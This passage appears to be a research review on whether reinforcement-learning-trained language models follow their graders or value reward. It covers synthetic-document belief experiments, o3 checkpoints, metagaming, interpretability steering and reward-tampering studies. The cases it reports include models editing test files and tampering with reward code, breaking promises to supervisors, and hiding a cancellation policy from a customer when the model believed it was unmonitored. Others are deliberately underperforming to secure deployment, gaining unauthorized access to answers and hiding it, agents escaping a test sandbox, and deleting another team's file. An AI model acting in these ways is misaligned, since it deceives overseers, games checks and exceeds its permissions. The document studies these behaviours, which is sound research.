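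Some existing work covers parts of this plan. Barzdukas and colleagues set a model's starting mixture of characters and then ran reinforcement learning, but the characters' skills didn't have to compete to improve, and none of the characters was about reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* cites that experiment as a demonstration of its own single-task model and lists training on multiple tasks as an open extension. In *SimHack*, hacking spread from one programming problem to others, which is evidence that hacking transfers between problems, though not that reasoning about reward does.

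Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints became more inclined to follow the grader as training went on, as we would expect if the generality argument is right. But they studied a single run and did not vary the number of environments, so the increase could have come from more training rather than more variety. A direct test would be to train copies of one model for the same total amount, each on a different number of environments, such as 10, 100 or 1,000. The test would also have to vary how many different mistakes the graders make, because a model trained with accurate graders could become more general just by getting better at following instructions.

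## Whether trained models follow what they believe the grader rewards

A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that does what people intended until the grader's rewards conflict with those intentions. Højmark and colleagues compare this to a medical classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital took them. Testing the classifier on X-rays from a new hospital would reveal the problem. Similarly, to detect a model that follows its grader, researchers need to change what the grader rewards, or at least what the model believes it rewards.

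Højmark and colleagues created the belief through synthetic document fine-tuning rather than simply stating it in the prompt, because a capable model may treat such a statement as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want. They had a language model write thousands of invented memos, articles and training manuals that treat a false claim as fact, then trained the model under study to predict this text. Afterwards the model tends to treat the claim as background knowledge, so the prompts in later tests don't have to mention it.

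### Why one false belief isn't enough

Most of the beliefs were about three Python style choices with no right answer: whether to build a list with a loop or in a single expression (a "comprehension"), whether to use single or double quotes, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop.

In the first version of the experiment, the documents described only one party's preferences. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The researchers call the second possibility belief transfer. For example, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional EU regulation requires comprehensions. The model reasoned that leadership would want to comply with the regulation, and wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please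 other parties responded about as strongly, so the researchers could not tell from the size of the response whom a model served.

The final version gives the grader and a rival opposite tastes. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learns the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account for OpenAI's research blog, define the grader gap as

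R(grader wants f, rival wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, rival wants f)

where f is a feature such as comprehensions and R is the share of a copy's answers that have it. If 80% of the first copy's answers use comprehensions and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. If the documents merely bring comprehensions to mind, they do so in both copies, and the effect largely cancels.

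Raw percentages have a drawback. A style that a model already uses 95% of the time can't rise by 20 points, however much the model cares about its grader. For most results, the researchers therefore convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting:

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, rival wants the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, rival wants f)

with logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). The gap in the example becomes about 2.2. On this scale, a rise from 95% to 99% counts about ten times as much as a rise from 50% to 54%. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make the logit infinite, so they add one imaginary answer of each kind before computing it.

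The grader's rivals are the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU regulation, which serves as a control because the researchers expected it to have little influence. Each pairing leaves some party's wishes unstated. For example, a model devoted to OpenAI might side with the company's grader against users because it assumes that the grader rewards what the company wants. That explanation doesn't apply when the grader is paired with leadership, because the documents say that leadership prefers the opposite of what the grader rewards. The evidence for grader-following is therefore strongest when the model sides with the grader against both users and leadership.

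Each combination of a party and a taste gets about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, and the totals for the four parties match to within about 500 tokens. The documents describe what each party rewards but never show an AI acting on it, because a model could simply copy that AI's behavior.

### Models with known loyalties

To check the method, the researchers built three model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. They trained one copy of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each copy, they put the model in a workspace full of conflicting requests, told it to serve one party and kept the attempts in which it did. Then they had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this party looked like its own aim, and fine-tuned on the result. When asked whom they optimize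 for, the grader organism named the grader on 99% of questions, the leadership organism named leadership on 94% and the user organism named users on 82%.

On short Python problems, each organism favored its own party over every rival. The grader organism favored the grader over users by 81 points. On three other coding tests, the grader and leadership organisms also favored their own parties, but the user organism slightly favored the grader over users.

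Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the user organism rather than to their method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader on all four tests, and OpenAI trains its models to rank company policy above user requests, so the user organism had more to unlearn. Its training moved the gap toward users on every test. This explanation is reasonable, but it means a single gap can mislead. Someone who didn't know the user organism's history would have concluded from three of the four tests that it slightly favored graders. Comparing two versions of the same model is safer, because any bias in the documents should affect both.

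### Four checkpoints of o3

The main comparison is of this safer kind. OpenAI's researchers took four checkpoints, or saved copies, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run for the o3 reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The team fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairings of the four parties and two directions per pairing.

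They tested these on 14 coding evaluations, four of which they had already used on the organisms. The other ten place the model in a morally loaded situation, such as filing an airline's safety report when the true readings would ground the fleet, and require it to write some Python. The researchers scored only the model's coding style, not its response to the moral problem. They included these ten because they expected unusual situations to make a model think more about how someone will judge it.

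Averaged over all 14 tests, the grader's advantage over users, leadership and EU law alike grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The table gives the estimated probability that the grader's advantage was larger at the late checkpoint.

| Test | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
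| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Multi-step programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the ethical dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank. The evidence is also weak on the programming exercises, which are among the tests closest to ordinary coding work. The researchers don't know why, but those tests may prompt less thought about graders, or the models may recall the documents less often on them. On the ten added tests, 20 of the 30 comparisons involving the grader had a probability above 0.95.

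A probability of 1.000 overstates the certainty, because the calculation accounts for random variation from sampling a limited number of answers but not from fine-tuning, and the team fine-tuned each setting only once. They did repeat one setting five times on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with a different draw of documents each time. The final rate of comprehensions varied only between 82% and 86%, a small range compared with most of the reported gaps. But any two draws shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation could be larger.

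### Breaking a promise

A model might follow its grader on minor matters of style, such as quotation marks, but ignore it on anything important. The team therefore wrote new documents about honesty. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while leadership wants the task finished.

In the test, the model needs a file-editing tool to complete a coding task. To get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and then broke it.

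| Checkpoint | Believes the grader wants the task finished | Believes the grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean the documents taught it to lie. The 9% is more informative because it shows that the late checkpoint usually kept its word once it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though it had also read that leadership wanted the task done. Either belief made the early checkpoint more honest than it had been before reading the documents. The researchers suspect that documents about honesty make a model more likely to consider honesty, regardless of what the grader wants.

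In one selected transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's unit tests would fail if it gave up, and decided to promise and edit the file anyway.

The stories in the documents resemble this test, so the late checkpoint may not have needed to generalize much. But the same fine-tuned models behaved similarly in a second test, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The belief about the grader changed the early checkpoint's behavior slightly and the late checkpoint's behavior a lot.

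### Models trained to cheat

In separate work, Redwood Research had trained two models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The models earned reward for passing the unit tests, and nobody checked how they passed them. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models and to the original models from before this training, using documents that never mention test files.

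On short Python problems, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheats. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood Research had also reported that training affected the gpt-oss model more strongly than Kimi. The gap also rose on most of the other tests. The main exception was Kimi on the promise test, where it almost never wrote code to catch errors, so the log-odds were too noisy to interpret.

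These results support the critics in a way that the o3 trend can't, because the researchers know what the graders got wrong and can compare each cheating model with an untrained counterpart. Learning only to edit test files wouldn't explain why a model changes its list style to suit a grader. Training that rewarded one kind of cheating apparently strengthened a broader habit of following the grader, as Christiano's argument would predict. But the effect was about four times larger in one model than in the other, and most developers try to avoid rewarding such blatant cheating.

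### Other explanations for the trend

The flat gaps between the other parties don't rule out that late o3 checkpoints simply absorb the documents better. Better absorption would make a slight preference for the grader show more clearly, while a model with no preference between users and EU law would still show none. It could therefore produce much the same results without any change in whom the model follows.

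Two other checks address this more directly. When asked what the grader preferred, fine-tuned models from every checkpoint answered almost perfectly. They also recalled the rival's preferences at high rates, with no systematic change over training. While writing code, however, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' contents more often. On the ten added tests, the share of reasoning traces mentioning them rose from about 1% to 11% among the longest fifth of traces. The researchers then recalculated the gap using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The grader's average advantage still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But this check uses very little data, because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added tests.

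When the models recalled a preference on the four original tests, it was almost always the grader's and hardly ever the rival's. A model that isn't thinking about users can't be knowingly overriding them, so the finding mostly weakens the idea that late checkpoints routinely weigh the two parties and choose the grader. A model that asks itself what the grader wants, and doesn't think to ask what users want, still fits the broad definition of a reward-seeker quite well.

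Several simpler explanations did not account for the trend. It remained when the researchers compared reasoning traces of similar length, used raw percentages instead of log-odds, or included garbled answers they had otherwise discarded. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the drop was similar for all four parties.

One largely untested explanation is that the idea of a grader may be closer to programming than the idea of company leadership is, so a model that thinks harder about code might think of graders more often for that reason alone. Højmark and colleagues suggest a test in which the grader conflicts with Python's official style guide, but they haven't run it. The rise on the morally loaded tests is some evidence against this explanation, although those tests also involve writing code.

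### When the preferences are in the prompt

The team also tested prompts that stated the conflicting preferences. Both the early and the late o3 checkpoint sided with the grader wherever in the prompt the preferences appeared, but this tendency did not consistently grow over training, which complicates the main finding. When the preferences were in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. When they were in the user's message, the gap against users rose from 56 to 69 points, while the gap against leadership fell from 50 to 48.

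Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint reasons more about whether it is being tested, which obscures the link between the stated preference and its behavior. It was also generally worse at following instructions, which would shrink its gaps regardless of its goal. Small changes to the prompt can also change the gaps greatly. With gpt-5.5, a later OpenAI model, the preferences in the user's message produced gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favor. Adding one line that hinted at a hidden catch changed these to 9 and 5 points against the grader.

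These are good reasons to distrust the prompt version. But the researchers distrust it partly because it didn't show the increase they expected, and whether there was an increase is the question at issue. The prompt version also passed its own validation test by correctly identifying the loyalties of models that had been told whom to serve. The document version still deserves more weight because it gives the model no obvious sign of a test. However, the trend appeared only in the document version, and the team had to revise the documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results.

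### What the trend means for the critics' prediction

The o3 results are what we would expect if Christiano were right that training gradually favors following the grader. The preference for the grader was already present at the early checkpoint and grew with further training, in a run meant to make a useful product rather than to demonstrate anything about reward. The results also fit Turner's 2025 concession about pretraining, but are harder to reconcile with his 2022 expectation that training would mostly build computations about the task.

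The researchers had no second run to compare, so they can't tell from the trend whether the preference grew because of predictable grader errors, the variety of tasks, or both. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a companion post, acknowledges that the results also fit a model that pleases graders for some further purpose.

All four checkpoints belong to one model family, and most of the tests are short programming tasks. The team also compared the grader with only three other possible influences on the model. One it left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, might matter more than the grader.

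The missing safety training matters too, because developers normally add it before release. A commenter on the forum post by Højmark and colleagues expected safety training to strengthen a model's loyalty to the company, perhaps enough to outweigh its preference for the grader. The commenter also gave some evidence against this, since the original gpt-oss-120b had been through safety training and still leaned toward the grader. Safety training therefore doesn't always remove the preference, but nobody has measured the same model before and after it. We can't tell from the o3 results how strongly the released o3, or any current model, follows its grader.

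By early December 2026, no independent team appeared to have repeated the o3 comparison. The researchers have released their documents, so others could run the test on open models as they train them. The closest follow-up, *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026), shares one author with the original study and changes a different belief. It used a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to seek reward, and made it a sales assistant for a fitness company with an unfair cancellation policy. When a notice in the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring the conversation, the model hid the policy from a customer 9% of the time before it read any synthetic documents, and 33% of the time after it read documents that made the notice credible. Without the notice, it almost never hid the policy. The same procedure had no effect on the ordinary gpt-oss-120b.

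Changing a belief about oversight changed the behavior of the reward-trained model but not the ordinary one, which supports the general approach. But Haroen and colleagues also found that the documents tended to weaken the model's reward-seeking, and that training on them often damaged reasoning on alignment tests while leaving ordinary capability scores largely intact. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar decline in their own model organisms, which chose their party's preferred action about 70% of the time before reading the documents and around 40% afterwards. They didn't broadly compare the o3 checkpoints' behavior on unrelated tasks before and after fine-tuning. If the documents did more damage to the early checkpoint than to the late one, some of the apparent growth in grader-following would come from the measurement.

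## Whether following the grader means valuing reward

The late o3 checkpoint changed its behavior to suit what it believed its grader rewarded. Turner's prediction is about something narrower, a system that mainly pursues the reward signal for its own sake. Models do sometimes write things that sound like this, such as "to get higher reward, I should do X". In his 2025 follow-up, Turner listed four things such a sentence could mean:

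- **Loose wording:** the model says "reward" when it means doing well.
- **Imitation:** the model has read that AIs reason about reward and repeats the pattern.
- **A means:** reward helps the model get something else it wants.
- **An end:** the model wants reward for its own sake.

Turner's 2022 essay argued only against reward as an end.

The experiments with contrastive beliefs make loose wording an unlikely explanation, at least for coding. A model that used "reward" to mean good work would have no reason to change its list style when only the grader favors the change and users prefer the opposite. Imitation is harder to rule out, because a model playing the part of a reward-seeking AI would also follow the grader. Its tendency to do so would have come from stories about AI rather than from reinforcement learning.

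These experiments also can't show whether a model seeks reward as a means or as an end. They measure reward-seeking in the broad sense that Højmark and colleagues use, which covers any model that acts on its beliefs about the grader, for any reason. The difference should appear once scores can no longer affect anything else the model cares about, but the documents in these experiments changed what the grader preferred, not whether its scores had consequences.

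### What models write about their graders

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied this kind of reasoning for OpenAI in March 2026. They call it "metagaming", a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside its scenario, even if it is wrong about what that feedback is.

The researchers followed o3 through part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero in capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense rose in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length barely changed. The model also searched its environment more often for a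 grader it assumed was there.

In one test, the model fills in a private survey about upgrades it would like, then has to give a copy to a safety board. A late checkpoint wrote that it had to choose its answers to the board "to maximize final reward", and that it only cared about its grade for this conversation. This sounds like wanting reward as an end, but it could also be loose wording, since the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. The same model used "Redwood", the name of a research group, for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing, which looks more like an association learned from text than a precise belief about who was grading it.

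Successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout this stretch of training, which makes it harder to attribute the growth in metagaming to points the model earned from its graders' mistakes. But thinking about hidden tests can also help with honest work, for example by reminding a programmer to handle cases that the visible tests miss.

Safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and falsification from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become honest for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

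OpenAI warns that it may be hard to tell whether metagaming is a means or an end. In the comments on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, the forum version of the study, someone asked how the model reasons about normal work like fixing bugs. The reply said the model was often just as "obsessed" with what the grader might check, but that this didn't show whether the reasoning was instrumental. A critical post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, disputes that the published transcripts show metagaming.

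### What happens inside the network

Two 2026 reports from Anthropic look at models' internal activity as well as their writing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes transcripts from early in training where the model speculates about a grader that nobody had mentioned. In one, while adding a post to a business's social media scheduler, it lists what "the grader probably checks". Anthropic saw no clear cases of the finished model reasoning this openly about a grader.

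The researchers also looked for thoughts about graders that the model didn't write down. They used a natural language autoencoder, which translates the network's activity at a single token into a short description. They sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, translated the activity at fifty random tokens in each, and had Claude judge whether the descriptions were about a grader. In about 5% of the episodes, the descriptions were about a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading. In 0.5% of episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its work to game the grader, but some of those prompts did mention grading.

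Anthropic calls this method preliminary and doesn't trust it to give precise rates. The tool can produce made-up descriptions, and checking only fifty tokens could easily miss a brief thought. The 5% is also an average over training, so it may not apply to the released model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one set of weights, reports that awareness of the grader grew over training in the coding environments where a model could most easily exploit the AI models grading it. Usually the model only recognized that a grader existed, but sometimes it seemed to be working out how to satisfy the grader.

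To test whether this awareness affected behavior, the researchers compared the network's activity on prompts that did and didn't mention grading. They then used the difference to suppress the representation of a grader while the model worked, a technique called steering. The steered model was less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions. It also earned less of the reward that graders gave for behavior. The reward fell most when the researchers suppressed a representation of using style to exploit an AI judge.

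Anthropic found a representation of the grader that grew over training, and the model earned less reward without it. This is close to what Christiano and other critics predicted. If weakening a computation lowers expected reward, the average policy-gradient update will probably strengthen it, so training probably strengthened this representation.

But the result doesn't show that the grader is what the model ultimately cares about. Suppose that in the earlier example of the coding agent with faulty tests, the grader weight is 2 and the task weight is 3. The table shows how removing either one changes the agent's average reward.

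| Grader weight | Task weight | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 |

Removing either weight costs the agent reward, so a drop in reward shows only that a computation was useful.

The representation could also be a cue that triggers a habit rather than a target the model pursues. A model might have learned to flag judgment calls whenever it seems to be in a graded task, regardless of what the grader wants. Suppressing its awareness of the grader would then remove the habit and the reward it earned. To rule this out, researchers would have to change what the model thinks the grader likes, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and see whether steering removes the model's response to that change.

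Other findings suggest the effects are modest. Steering mostly changed how the model presented its work, not the code it wrote. Awareness of a grader was low in transcripts of real use inside the company. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the same habits and the reward declined, but awareness of the grader fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts must contribute to it too. All these results come from a version of the model that differs from the released one in important ways. Anthropic doesn't consider them a cause for concern about the model's alignment.

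### When a model can change its own reward

Turner's main evidence is an older experiment on tampering. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering users to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then put it in an environment where it could edit the code that computed its reward, something it had never practiced. Turner reports 8 edits in 33,000 trials. The paper reports 45 in 32,768, which is still far below 1%, and in 7 of those cases the model also changed the tests to hide what it had done.

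The low rate fits Turner's prediction, since the model usually left its reward alone even after extensive practice at gaming. But the model had far less reinforcement learning than developers use now. The critics also have some support, because a version trained without the gaming tasks never edited its reward, so the practice did produce some tampering.

Later models have tampered much more often. Redwood Research's coding models edited their test files, and some models in *Countdown-Code* cheated most of the time. But training had directly rewarded the cheating in those studies, so the models may only have been repeating what had earned reward before. Denison's experiment is better evidence about what a model is pursuing, because it tested whether the model would tamper without having practiced it.

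Leading models have also taken elaborate steps to learn how they will be scored. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal details of a secret test suite. In another case, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

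These are serious failures, and the Claude model was trying to deceive whoever checked its score. But a model could do all of this to succeed at the test it was given, without having reward in general as a goal.

### The same kind of training, very different cheating rates

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

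Reinforcement learning is standard for such models, so the wide range suggests that the outcome depends on more than the update rule. Developers keep most training details secret, and some of the difference could come from their algorithms. But the rates also vary widely within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Better graders, different starting tendencies and safety training could all produce gaps like these.

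The cheating rates don't measure how much a model values reward. Gray Swan counts other shortcuts and oversteps as cheating, as well as tampering with the scorer. In one example from Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using. Such carelessness needn't involve any thought about a score. A low rate is also ambiguous, because a model that wants a good score and recognizes a safety test has good reason not to cheat.

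### Has anything met Turner's criteria?

Turner's prediction fails only if a single system meets all three of his published conditions.

Turner's first condition is that the system reliably chooses reward over the task. The closest published tests of this are on o3. In one, the prompt includes a hint that the grader rewards a different kind of number from the one the user asks for. Across their tests of this kind, Højmark and colleagues found that two checkpoints took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts, well short of the 70% that Turner requires. The late checkpoint's broken promises don't count toward this condition, because it gave up honesty to complete the task rather than giving up the task for reward.

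The o3 checkpoints also searched for and read their graders, in up to a third of samples on some tests. Reading a grader can help a model exploit it but doesn't change the reward signal.

| System | Chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time? | From standard reinforcement learning? | Tried to influence the reward signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 checkpoints | No, about 40% in the closest tests | Yes | Read graders, which isn't enough |
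| Redwood Research's coding models | No direct test | Arguably, though nobody checked for cheating | Yes, by editing test files |
| The model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | No direct test | No, researchers designed the tasks to teach gaming | Yes, but in far fewer than 1% of trials |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, training version | No direct test | Yes | Adapted its style to graders, which isn't enough |

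None of these systems meets all three conditions, so both Turner's prediction and his stricter one still stand as of early December 2026. Some systems now meet individual conditions, and the main gap is the lack of a direct experiment. Redwood Research's models are obvious candidates because they already tamper with tests. Researchers would need to offer them a choice between completing a task without reward and getting reward without completing it, on many kinds of task beyond coding.

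Even a clear success there wouldn't show that a model values reward as an end. The criteria cover only behavior, and a model whose goal is to be deployed could make the same choices because it expects reward to help it achieve that.

### A test that could separate an end from a means

Alex Mallen distinguishes reward-seekers from influence-seekers, which want their own patterns to persist into deployment. This distinction suggests a better test, which has to separate reward from influence because high reward normally satisfies both kinds of AI.

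Researchers could do this with synthetic documents like those in the o3 experiments. Suppose the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The documents would teach each of four copies of a model a different combination of beliefs about whether anything scores its answers and whether its answers affect which version of the model survives. The copy taught that its answers have consequences but no score would learn that developers, who also prefer comprehensions, read the answers and use them to choose which version to release. The table shows when each kind of model would have a reason to write comprehensions.

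| What the copy believes | Reward-seeker | Influence-seeker | Model that serves users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers get a score, and the score has consequences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answers get a score, but it has no consequences | Yes | No | No |
| Answers get no score, but they have consequences | No | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | No | No |

Let R be the share of a copy's answers that use comprehensions. Two differences in log-odds would then measure the two motives separately:

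reward as an end = logit R(score only) − logit R(neither)

reward as a means = logit R(consequences only) − logit R(neither)

For example, suppose a model uses comprehensions 10% of the time when it believes there is neither a score nor consequences, 15% when it believes there is only a score, and 80% when it believes there are only consequences. The score raises the log-odds of using comprehensions by about 0.5 and the consequences raise them by about 3.6, which would suggest that the model values reward mostly as a means. Both increases could also be large in another model.

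The hard part would be getting the model to believe the documents. An influence-seeker that suspects the score still matters will keep pleasing the grader, and will look like a model that wants reward as an end. A model also may not regard a score as reward if no update follows. One solution would be to teach it that developers apply the update and then restore the old weights, so that the reward is real but its effects don't last.

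Another approach is to make reward and influence conflict, as Mallen and Shlegeris's honest test does. In a similar test in OpenAI's metagaming study, the model takes a knowledge test after learning that a score above a threshold will block its deployment. A model that wants the highest score should answer as well as it can, while one that wants to be deployed has a reason to fail on purpose. Deliberate failure rose from 1.7% of samples late in capabilities training to 10.8% in the released o3. The researchers think the motive was at least partly concern about deployment or restrictions on the model's abilities.

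This is some evidence of a model giving up a high score to protect its future, at least in a minority of cases. It isn't conclusive, because the prompt included the fact that the model was in an evaluation, and the model might have guessed that a hidden grader would reward it for failing. Teaching it the same facts through synthetic documents instead would make that guess less likely.
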